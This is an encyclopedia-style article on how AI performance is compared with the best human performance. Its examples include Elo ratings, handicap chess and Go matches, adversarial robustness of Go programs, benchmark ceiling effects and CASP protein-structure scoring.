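# Domains where machines can be measured against, and above, the best human performance

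## What it takes to show that a machine is better than the best human

One of the oldest ways to track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is to give a person and a program the same task and compare their scores. Machines now clearly beat the best people at chess and Go, at predicting the shapes of proteins, at forecasting the tracks of hurricanes and in parts of mathematics. In other domains, such as writing or political judgement, there is no agreed way to make the comparison once a machine comes near the best people. This difference depends partly on how good the machines are and partly on how well anyone can score them.

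According to Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, machine-learning researchers usually consider a problem solved once the best system, working alone, beats a human baseline. A weak baseline or a badly built test can therefore lead them to consider a problem solved when it is not.

### Terms and a scale

Ground truth is the correct answer or actual result used to score a performance, such as the path a hurricane took. A measure is the procedure that turns a performance into a score or a win, such as recording the result of a game, calculating a distance error, or checking a proof. A domain can have a good measure without a known ground truth for every step. Chess games, for example, have indisputable results even though nobody knows the correct move in most positions.

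The best-human baseline is the score of the strongest available people under stated conditions, not of average people or average experts. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance on the measure. A ceiling effect occurs when a test fails to separate performers because they all score at or near its maximum.

A common scale of machine performance has five steps: sub-human (worse than most people), par-human (similar to most people), high-human (better than most people), superhuman (better than every human) and optimal (impossible to improve on). A superhuman program can still make mistakes. The top two steps do not always come in that order, because a program that plays a game perfectly is not superhuman if people also play it perfectly.

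People use "superhuman" loosely. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) lists four readings: better than the average person, better than the average expert, better than any human, or better than all of humanity working together. Only the last two support a claim about the best human, and that claim holds only for the stated measure. The paper also discusses the high marks that GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, earned on the American bar exam. Such marks can be superhuman as exam results, but they do not show that the model could practise law, because the exam predicts professional skill through correlations in humans that may not hold for a machine.

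To show that a machine is superhuman, a comparison has to meet three requirements. The measure must not depend on the judgement of the people the machine is supposed to surpass. Its range must extend past the best score those people can reach. The comparison must also be fair to the humans, which means choosing strong enough people and testing them on the same tasks and under the same conditions as the machine.

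### Grandmasters as judges

David Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* uses chess to show the problem with human judges. In 1970, the program Mac Hack VI played decently and won some tournaments, but it could not compete with grandmasters, the holders of the highest title in chess. Someone tracking the progress of such programs could have asked grandmasters to grade whether each program found the best moves, or at least avoided blunders. Manheim thinks this would have worked for decades, ranking programs in roughly the order of their real strength. By the late 1990s it would have stopped working, because the moves that grandmasters play are not always the moves that win. A decade later, when every chess engine was stronger than the best humans, the grades would have been meaningless.

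When grandmasters grade a chess program's moves, the grade measures how often the program agrees with them. They count each disagreement as the program's mistake, which is nearly always right while the program is weak and nearly always wrong once it is much stronger than they are. Suppose that a grandmaster finds the best move in 90 positions out of 100. A perfect program agrees with the grandmaster 90 times and gets a grade of 90. A program that copies every move the grandmaster makes gets 100. A third program, which repeats the grandmaster's ten errors and adds ten of its own, also gets 90, the same as the perfect program. The grades no longer rank programs by strength, and a higher grade may mean only that a program imitates the grandmaster more closely.

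Chess programs can be measured even when no human can beat them, because they can play one another. The results yield Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score against each other. A grandmaster could not have learned enough by playing a program, because someone who loses every game cannot necessarily tell whether the opponent is slightly or vastly better. Manheim says people know from games between programs that chess engines did not pull far ahead of the best grandmasters until about a decade after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

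This is not possible in many domains. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) notes that treating human labels as ground truth assumes that the labellers are better than the model. Manheim gives medical examples of the problem. If a system detects a cancer that no doctor can see on the scan, a test built on doctors' labels counts the detection as an error. Somebody could discover the truth a year later by checking which patients fell ill, though Manheim doubts that anyone would bother. Treatment is even harder to assess, because doctors would reject a prescription that looked wrong to them, so the patient would never take the drug and no outcome would show that the system was right.

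Manheim concludes that when systems become superhuman in most domains, people will not know it. By "superhuman" he means far better than the top humans, which is more than the strict definition requires. He makes an exception for mathematics, where a rigorous proof that no human could find would establish that a system is superhuman. His conclusion applies less widely if many other tasks, like mathematics and chess, have a measure that still works once machines surpass humans.

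### Tests that run out of room

In tic-tac-toe, a program can play optimally without being superhuman. Two players who make no mistakes always draw, and most adults can learn to play that well, so no program can be better than the best humans.

An exam can't show which of two entrants is better if both get full marks, even when its subject has many harder problems. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for people under 20, sets six problems worth 42 points in total. In 2024 a Google system solved four of the six and reached a silver-medal score. In 2025 models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores, but five contestants had full marks and the models did not, so the exam still separated the models from the best contestants. In July 2026, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu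 announced full marks for their models, as did seven of the 666 human contestants. The investor Deedy Das gave the questions to four other models himself, and all four scored 42.

Any of those systems would have received the same score whether it was barely as good as the seven young people or far better. The contest also never included the best living mathematicians, most of whom are too old to enter.

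Rules can also limit what a comparison measures. Manheim points out that self-driving cars keep to the speed limit, so their accident record, however good, cannot show whether they would also be safer than people at much higher speeds.

The usual remedy for a ceiling effect is a harder benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). But a human baseline loses most of its use when a harder benchmark replaces the one on which people were scored, as Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. Researchers then have to find human test-takers again, and fewer people are worth testing as the questions get harder.

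### Which humans, and how many

Studies of creativity show how much it matters which humans a machine is compared with. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models*, gave GPT-4 and 151 people three tests of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many unusual ideas. GPT-4's answers were more original and more elaborate, and the paper's full title includes the claim that such models are "more creative than humans". Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, asked 256 people and three chatbots for uncommon uses of everyday objects. The chatbots did better on average, partly because many people gave poor answers, but the best human ideas matched or exceeded the chatbots' ideas.

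Beating the average person does not make a model superhuman. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4's average score was higher than the human average on a test that asks for unrelated words. On a word-association test in *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025), leading models were level with ordinary people, but the best person scored 0.850 and the best model 0.825. The results hardly conflict, although the titles seem to, because the first paper reports an average and the second also reports the top scores. All of these models are old, and current ones may do better.

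A machine that beats everyone in a random sample of people may still be worse than the best human. A sample of 256 people has only about a 2.5 per cent chance of including anyone from the top ten-thousandth of the population. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend giving people and systems the same tasks, instructions and tools, and reporting the percentage of people whom a system outperforms. Their human sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. They warn that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, and that the uncertainty around a sample's maximum, which is one person's score, is difficult to quantify. Their method suits claims about most people, but a claim about the best human requires finding the best performers, as chess tournaments do.

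Even when the people tested are strong, the human baseline depends on how their results are combined. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* (2025) tested about forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts on difficult mathematics. They worked in eight teams, each with four and a half hours, 23 questions and internet access. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the strongest model on the benchmark, solved 22 per cent of the questions, more than the average team but less than the roughly 35 per cent that at least one team solved. The combined figure is a demanding standard because it gives humans eight attempts at each question, but the team average does not represent the best human performance. Models have since far exceeded both figures.

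Most published baselines rest on less effort than this. Romero and colleagues draw on a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which they credit with documenting small or convenience samples (whoever was easy to recruit), inconsistent test sets for people and models, and missing reports of uncertainty. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which cites the same review, collected human scores in March 2026 in order to place groups of people on one scale with AI models. A selection shows how thin the material is:

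| Benchmark | Who supplied the human score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| VPCT (visual physics puzzles) | Three volunteers | 100% |
| SimpleBench (everyday reasoning) | Nine non-specialists | 83.7% |
| MATH (competition problems) | One doctoral student in computer science | 40% |
| MATH | One three-time Olympiad gold medallist | 90% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Experts with or pursuing doctorates in the field | 81.2% |
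| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level experts recruited by OpenAI | 69.7% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | Nobody: the benchmark's authors estimated an expert score | 89.8% |

GPQA Diamond has two expert scores, and a model that answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly would be above or below the experts depending on which group it was compared with. The comparisons with a doctoral student and a medallist each rely on one person, so nobody can say how much another student or medallist would have differed. The Lab's closest equivalent to a best-human baseline on technical tests, its "Top Performer" tier, consists of the medallist and one top player of a game about guessing locations from photographs.

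Comparisons are distorted in a less obvious way when the scores come from different test items. The Lab used the two MATH scores as baselines for level 5, the hardest problems in that benchmark, although the scores came from problems of all levels. When the Lab included every benchmark, average people came out as more capable than experts, because the average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for humans and were long hard for AI, while the experts had taken difficult science tests. The Lab's main analysis therefore leaves out eight of the 38 benchmarks.

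A reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), would expose many of these faults. Developers who follow it report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how the human test differed from the machine's. Reporting these details does not fix a poor comparison, which leaves open whether the machine or the human is better. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of claims about language-understanding systems, found no real evidence that the systems of the time were superhuman, but added that without properly designed tests nobody could claim that humans were still better.

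### Scales tied to the whole human distribution

Romero and colleagues propose to stop comparing models with whichever people happened to take a test. They would place every test question on a scale set by the whole world population. If *p* is the share of the world's people who would answer a question correctly, its level is

L = −log<sub>B</sub>(p)

where B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2, and one that a single person in 100,000 can answer is at level 5. A model that reliably succeeds at a given level then has a position in the human distribution, whatever benchmark the question came from.

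Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world population, so the researchers estimate *p*. They took questions with known success rates from five public sources, including school assessments and reasoning tests. A language model rated each question's demands on 18 dimensions, such as attention or knowledge. The researchers also gave language models a description of the people tested, their success rate and a description of the world population, and had the models predict the world population's success rate.

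The researchers tested the predictions by having the models extrapolate from one subgroup, such as younger participants, to a full sample whose results were already known. On ICAR, a set of open reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the subgroups' unadjusted rates. On TIMSS, an international assessment of school mathematics and science, the error was 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS predictions correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup rates, so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse. Because TIMSS covers many countries, it is closer than ICAR to the real task of extrapolating to the whole world, where there are no known results to check against.

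The levels were also unevenly spaced. One step up in the volume of material to process cut the estimated share of people who succeed about 32-fold, one step in knowledge cut it about fivefold, and one step in comprehension barely changed it. The researchers propose recalibrating each dimension separately.

The top of the scale, level 5, is still too low to support claims about the best human. With a base of 10, one person in 100,000 succeeds at that level, or about 80,000 people worldwide. With the recalibrated base for knowledge, about 5.1, roughly one in 3,500 succeeds, or more than two million people. To single out one person among eight billion, a base-10 scale would have to reach about level 9.9, with questions that only that person could answer.

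## Contests against the best players

Contests such as chess matches can measure play above human level because the rules decide the winner and programs can play each other once people are too weak to be useful opponents. Programming contests also have definite results, but a computer scores each entry separately.

### From win records to ratings

In the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has this expected score per game:

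expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The expected score is 50 per cent between equally rated players. It rises to 64 per cent with a rating lead of 100 points, 76 per cent with 200 points and 91 per cent, or odds of ten to one, with 400 points.

The formula also works backwards, from a score *s* to a gap in ratings: d = 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(s / (1 − s)). Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, report that their program beat the strongest human player of an online strategy game by 189 games to 67. The ratio of wins to losses is 2.82 and its logarithm is 0.450, so the gap is about 180 points.

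The same program won all 13 of its rated games against an older program called Human.exe. A perfect record gives a minimum for the rating gap but no finite estimate of it. With 95 per cent confidence, the winner's true win rate was at least 79 per cent, which means a lead of at least about 230 points.

Ratings can be chained to compare players who have never met. If program B leads the best human by 200 points and program C leads B by another 200, the formula predicts that C would score 91 per cent against the human. Chess engines get ratings far above any person's in this way. The method works only if strength can be ranked on a single scale, so that whoever beats a stronger player also beats a weaker one. That is roughly true of chess engines, but there is a striking exception in Go.

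### Chess, Go and poker

Deep Blue won its 1997 match against Kasparov with two wins, one loss and three draws. Under the Elo formula, that score is a lead of 58 points, but it comes from only six games, and Kasparov had won their match the year before. This narrow result is consistent with Manheim's much later date for engines pulling far ahead.

Go took longer because a 19×19 board offers too many moves for the search methods that worked in chess. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from the Google subsidiary DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. According to Fortune (2016), no Go program had previously beaten a professional without a handicap. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, 4–1, and in 2017 a later version beat the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0.

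The next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and learned by self-play. In self-play, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it, a program plays against itself and searches possible continuations for better moves than its neural network would choose unaided. The network trains on those moves, and the improved network plays the next round. Because the program always faces an opponent of its own strength, the training examples start easy and can keep getting harder even after it has surpassed every human.

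Poker adds hidden cards and enough luck that a weak player can stay ahead for thousands of hands. In January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt the same cards twice with the sides reversed. Libratus won by about 15 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands. Its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019.

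### The Generals.io ladder

Straka and colleagues' program won 189–67 at Generals.io, a game with a few thousand active players. Two players move armies across a grid in half-second turns, and each tries to capture the other's home base, the "general". They see only the cells next to their own territory and a scoreboard of each side's total land and army.

Straka and colleagues trained their agent by self-play for seven days on four graphics processors, with a reward based only on winning or losing. From 8 April to 8 June 2026 they ran one fixed version on the public ladder, where the site's matchmaker chose its opponents. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5 per cent. It won 88 per cent of its games against people rated below 80 on the site's scale and 70 per cent against people rated 100 or more.

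The agent came first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped the two months. These are ten readings of one continuous record, as the researchers point out, and so they are weaker evidence than ten separate tournaments would be. The researchers also collected all 173,776 ranked games that 14,616 players had played in the period, merged the accounts they knew to belong to one person, and recalculated everyone's rating from a common start. After each game the Elo system changes a player's rating by

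K × (actual score − expected score)

where K determines how quickly old results fade. A rating reflects roughly the last 400/K games.

| K | Games a rating reflects | Agent's lead over the next player | Chance that someone is rated as high, all players | The same, players with 100 games or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 40 | 154 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 20 | about 20 | 137 | 6% | 3% |
| 40 | about 10 | 156 | 25% | 11% |

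The agent led under every setting, but its lead over the whole field is statistically secure only at K = 10. When the ratings give more weight to recent games, a player with a few dozen games and a good streak can reach the agent's rating by luck. The researchers also used OpenSkill, a system that tracks how uncertain each rating is. It gave a 98 to 99 per cent chance that the agent was stronger than every player with at least 100 games. That chance fell to between 65 and 72 per cent when they let uncertainty grow while a player was inactive, using a rule they had guessed from the site's published ratings.

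The head-to-head records avoid most of these difficulties. The community regards Mithraaaa, who lost the 256-game series, as the best player of all time, and luck can't plausibly explain a score of 189–67. The 32–18 record against shimatetsu is much weaker evidence. It implies a lead of 100 rating points, but the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence range is a win rate of 51 per cent, or a lead of about 7 points. During the two months the agent won 25–17, and it would achieve a score at least that good against an evenly matched opponent about one time in seven. The difference became statistically significant only with the eight games played afterwards, of which the agent won seven.

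"Better than every human" here means better than everyone in a fairly small community. Some of the margin may also come from speed, since people have hardly any time to think in a half-second turn, while the agent needed about 32 milliseconds per move on a laptop.

### Stratego and other games with hidden information

Machines took longer to beat the best players at Stratego than at poker because Stratego involves far more hidden information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. An opponent in two-player Texas hold'em can hold any of 1,326 hands, while a Stratego opponent can have more than 10<sup>33</sup> arrangements. An earlier industrial effort spent millions of dollars on computing without surpassing the best human players.

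*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, which cost a few thousand dollars to train. One network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a second predicts the hidden pieces. Before each move, the program samples plausible arrangements of those pieces from the second network, plays out its candidate moves against them and shifts towards the moves that do best.

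Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent over 600 weeks at the top of the ranking. It won 15, lost one and drew four. The researchers spread the games over three weeks so that Niemeijer could rest and prepare, told him that the program would not adapt to him, and paid him extra for every win and draw. A former world champion considered these conditions a large handicap for the program. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship.

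| Contest | Wins–losses–draws | Program's score | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue v Kasparov (chess, 1997) | 2–1–3 | 58% | 58 |
| AlphaGo v Lee Sedol (Go, 2016) | 4–1–0 | 80% | 241 |
| Ataraxos v Niemeijer (Stratego) | 15–1–4 | 85% | 301 |
| Generals.io agent v Mithraaaa | 189–67–0 | 74% | 180 |
| Generals.io agent v shimatetsu | 32–18–0 | 64% | 100 |

The gaps are not comparable between games. Good Stratego players have to randomise and take risks, so even a much weaker player sometimes wins, and scores as high as 85 per cent were unprecedented at the top level. In a game with less chance, the same superiority would produce a wider gap. The figures in the first three rows also come from so few games that the true gaps could be far from those shown.

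Sokota and colleagues went on to beat three of the four top-ranked players of Barrage, a faster Stratego variant, in four series of 50 games. They also applied the method to the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*, but tested it only against other programs, so that result is a record only among machines. Hanabi is a cooperative card game, so performance is measured by the team's score.

A similar match took place in Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares their pieces can reach. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes Obscuro, which scored 85 per cent over 1,000 games against the previous best program. Its developers then invited the top human player to play it in 20 games over two days, with a night to study the first ten. They concluded from the match that Obscuro was superhuman. Each player had three minutes plus two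 seconds per move, the usual pace for this variant, so the match shows little about slower play.

### Handicaps as a measure of headroom

When a program wins nearly every game, further games on equal terms reveal little. A handicap makes the score informative again and also helps measure how much better than the human it is possible to play. A chess player who starts with a large material advantage would win every time with perfect play. If the player loses anyway, their mistakes must have outweighed the advantage, so the largest handicap a program can overcome gives a minimum for how far the human is from perfect play.

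Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which Leela, an open-source chess program, started without its queen, the most powerful piece, and its human opponents started without one knight. The volunteers who run Leela in handicap games offered $300 to the first titled player with a high online rating who could beat it over 30 consecutive blitz games. With three minutes per player for the whole game, Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, so the organisers added one second per move.

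Strong players later played more than 400 games at the slower pace. Several grandmasters scored well below even. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating from the international chess federation FIDE is above 2700, finished ahead. He scored 20–14 despite a losing record on his first day, and credited his many earlier games against the version of Leela that gives up a whole queen. His lead over 34 games is small enough that he and the engine might have been about equal at these odds. The second-best result was 25–32.

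A queen is normally valued at nine pawns and a knight at three. Grandmasters who start a queen or knight ahead and still lose in blitz give away the equivalent of several pawns per game. Their play could improve by at least that much, since a better program might be able to give a larger handicap.

### Why the margin shrinks with thinking time

On 29 November 2025, 19 players in Jerusalem played the chess engine Leela, which started most games without a rook. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew eight and lost five. The players' average rating was 2166, and Leela's score of 71 per cent gave it a performance rating 155 points higher, at 2321. In earlier blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, its performance rating was 2909.

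The difference of almost 600 points probably overstates the effect of time a little. Many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers who may have been stronger than their ratings, and the two groups were far apart in strength. Leela also moved at blitz speed in both settings, so only the humans gained time. Still, the extra time clearly helped the humans, including in the queen-for-knight games, where Leela performed more than 100 points better before the extra second was added. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so one second per move added over a minute to a three-minute allowance.

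Extra time helps people avoid the oversights that lose them their advantage. In Jerusalem, Leela kept positions complicated until its opponent missed something. Another engine graded the accuracy of the moves. No human won with less than 97 per cent, and some lost with over 90 per cent. In *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*, Cerioli and Lee (2025) measured tension by how densely the pieces attack and defend one another. Top programs keep tension high for longer than grandmasters, who tend to simplify. People tolerate more tension in slower games, where they have more time to handle the complexity.

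At this slow pace, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a player rated 2400 would break even at rook odds and one rated 2600 at knight odds. The world's best players are rated around 2800, so they would presumably beat Leela with an extra knight. The knight estimate rests on very few games at this pace, but it suggests that strong players need Leela to take a much smaller handicap than the one at which most grandmasters failed to win in blitz.

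In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. He placed two stones before KataGo's first move and had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that he won the deciding third game by 11.5 points.

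A two-stone handicap is worth about 17 or 18 points, so KataGo recovered roughly 13 points of it in the second game and six in the third. These figures are only a rough guide to the difference in strength, because a player who is ahead often gives up points for safety, and Shin avoided fights to protect his lead. Without the handicap, he would very probably have lost. Still, the match puts KataGo about two stones above the best human at these time limits.

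The human baseline has also risen. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, which found that human Go players had improved by learning from the unconventional moves of superhuman programs. Any margin measured today is therefore over players who have learned from these programs.

### Programs tuned to give odds

A chess program normally assumes that its opponent will reply as well as the program itself would. This works badly when the program plays without a queen, because every move loses against such an opponent. The program therefore has little reason to prefer a move that sets a difficult problem over one that allows an easy exchange of pieces.

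The handicap versions of Leela have their own opening books and search settings, and most have networks trained for a particular handicap. They calculate as if the opponent were just strong enough to score 50 per cent from the starting position. This makes them keep the position blocked or chaotic, where a person is likely to make mistakes, even when a perfect opponent would punish this. It also makes them accept draws by repetition when they are far behind, which weaker players are happy to take.

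The results therefore measure how well a specialised program exploits human mistakes. An engine built for even games against other engines would probably give smaller handicaps, and the handicap version might not do well in an engine tournament.

### Where contests reach their upper limit

In some games nobody can improve on the best programs. Researchers call a game solved when they know the result of perfect play and have a strategy that guarantees it. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw and produced a program that can't lose. Even before that, the best human had little room to improve. Marion Tinsley, who lost only a handful of games in four decades, beat Schaeffer's earlier program Chinook in 1992 with four wins, two losses and 33 draws.

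Two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, is very nearly solved. Because poker involves luck, perfect play means using a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. A strategy's exploitability is the average amount it loses per hand to the opponent best equipped to beat it. In 2015 another Alberta team computed a strategy whose exploitability was below a thousandth of a big blind per hand. A person who knew all its weaknesses and played against it for a lifetime could not be confident of finishing ahead. However, the strategy does not win as much as possible from weak players, because it never departs from safe play to exploit their habits.

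Complete tables of perfect play exist only for chess positions with seven or fewer pieces. Most experts expect perfect play from the starting position to end in a draw, and the best programs already draw most of their games against one another. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, its program AlphaZero won 155 games against the engine Stockfish, lost six and drew 839. AlphaZero won about 26 times as many games as it lost, but because most games were drawn, it scored only 57 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo rating points.

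Elo ratings have a ceiling effect when most games between top players are drawn. If a perfect player beat today's best chess engine twice in 100 games and drew the rest, the Elo formula would put the perfect player only seven points ahead. Organisers of engine tournaments get more decisive games by starting from lopsided opening positions, which each program plays from both sides, but the resulting ratings then depend on the openings chosen.

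### Go programs that lose to bad players

A program with a solved game's strategy is safe against every opponent, but Go has shown that a high rating doesn't guarantee this. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary, a program trained only to beat KataGo. It repeatedly played a frozen copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its replies.

The adversary learned to provoke one blunder. It lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring, because KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, far more than it needs to play at superhuman level, according to the project's site, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

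The Elo formula would place the adversary about 620 points above KataGo, yet it loses to amateurs, who notice the ring forming and defend it. KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no set of ratings can describe all three results.

KataGo is still superhuman by the usual measure, its results against humans who play normal Go. But a rating is an average over opponents who are trying to play well in general, so it does not cover an opponent who has searched for one program's weaknesses. KataGo's worst case is worse than an amateur's. The Stratego match was a limited test of this kind of weakness, because Niemeijer had three weeks to look for one in a program that could not change. But a person playing 20 games has much less chance of finding a weakness than an adversary trained on millions of positions.

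In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small share of training games from positions with vulnerable rings. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which a KataGo network and an adversary took turns training against each other. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

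The first two defences worked against the attacks they had trained on, and the original adversary rarely beat the transformer. None of them held against a new or retrained adversary:

| Defended program | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
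| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the successful attacks varied the ring by making it larger or changing the shape inside it. People hardly notice the difference and can defend just as easily. One attack was new. It got the December 2023 version to give away two stones for nothing and won 91 per cent of games at a lower search setting.

The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the program it attacked, won 81 per cent of games against the arms-race version when that version searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. *ResTNet* (2024) reports another partial success. Its network mixes convolutional and transformer layers, and the original adversary, which had won about 70 per cent of games on average, did significantly worse against it. However, that adversary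 was a fixed attack, which Tseng and colleagues found easy to defend against, and one trained against the new network would be a harder test.

Self-play may leave a program with weaknesses. A program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter a strategy that it misjudges, because the copies misjudge it too. Training against more varied opponents might help, as might a defence that keeps learning while under attack.

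### Contests with machines that move

Physical contests also have clear winners, but a robot can win through faster reactions or better sensors as well as better decisions. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported that their drone Swift had raced three human champions, won 15 of 25 races, and set the fastest time. Swift flew itself with an onboard camera and computer. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots. It also had readings from motion sensors, which the pilots lacked because they steered by video. The pilots were better at continuing after a crash.

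Swift's 15–10 score corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points, on one indoor track that it had practised in simulation. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi against three former champions of the Drone Racing League. This was a stricter test because outsiders organised the event and built the track.

A Google DeepMind robot played table tennis against 29 people in 2024 and won 13 of the matches. It beat all the beginners and 55 per cent of the intermediate players but lost every match against advanced ones. The matches used modified rules because the robot could not serve. Its developers had chosen opponents from across the whole range of amateur skill, so the matches could establish its level even though it was well short of the best humans.

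## Predictions checked against measurements of nature: protein structure and weather

Programs that predict the shape of a protein or the path of a hurricane can be scored against measurements of nature, so they do not need an opponent. People and programs submit their predictions before the correct answer is available to them. After a laboratory publishes its measurement of the protein, or the hurricane has passed, a formula converts the difference between prediction and measurement into a score.

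These predictions are scored against measurements, so no expert has to judge which one looks better, and no program can have seen the answer in training. Forecasts of elections and economic events can be tested the same way, but a single hurricane season produces hundreds of forecasts, and each can be checked within five days. Even the best possible predictor would fall short of a perfect score, because laboratory measurements contain errors and weather is only partly predictable.

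### Blind trials for protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, but finding it by experiment can take months or years. Every two years since 1994, a trial called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested how well anyone can calculate the shape from the sequence of residues.

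*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes how laboratories tell the organisers about unpublished structures, the organisers release the sequences, and research groups submit predicted atom positions. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures, without knowing who made each prediction. Assessors cannot compete in the part of the trial that they assess (CASP, 2026). In the 2024 round, CASP16, 110 groups from 22 countries submitted more than 128,000 predictions for 101 targets, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025).

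Keeping the test structures secret matters more now that programs train on most of the structures ever published. In *RNA Puzzles*, a talk about a similar series of trials for RNA, Miao (2026) calls data leakage a real risk. A program that has trained on a structure, or a close relative of it, can seem to predict what it has partly memorised.

The human competitors are research groups with computers, since nobody can work out a protein's shape unaided. CASP separates expert groups, which can choose between programs and inspect and correct the results, from servers, which return predictions automatically. Partway through the 2026 round, CASP listed 195 expert groups and 74 servers. For much of CASP's history, methods with human input did better. The human baseline here is therefore the strongest expert group with its software.

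### How the GDT score works

CASP's main score for a single protein chain is the global distance test, or GDT. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and find the percentage of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 ångströms apart. The score is the average of the four percentages:

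GDT = (P<sub>1</sub> + P<sub>2</sub> + P<sub>4</sub> + P<sub>8</sub>) / 4

If 60 per cent of the residues are within 1 ångström, 80 per cent within 2, 95 per cent within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 83.75 out of 100.

The four cutoffs give partial credit to a prediction that has the right overall shape but the wrong details. They also limit the effect of one misplaced loop, which could greatly increase an average distance. But a prediction whose residues are all within 1 ångström scores 100 whether its typical error is 0.9 or 0.1 ångström. The score also uses only one backbone atom per residue, so it does not measure the side chains, which stick out from the backbone and often determine how a drug binds.

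### AlphaFold 2 and the expert groups

In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT of 92.4 across all targets in CASP14. Researchers informally treat a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. On targets of moderate difficulty AlphaFold 2 scored about 90, while the best of the other teams typically scored 75. Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who organise CASP, think the program largely solved structure prediction for single protein chains.

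The other teams included the world's leading specialists, so the result was superhuman on this measure. But the specialists relied on software, and DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 as an expert group, whose staff intervened by hand on some targets, so it was not quite a contest between people and a machine.

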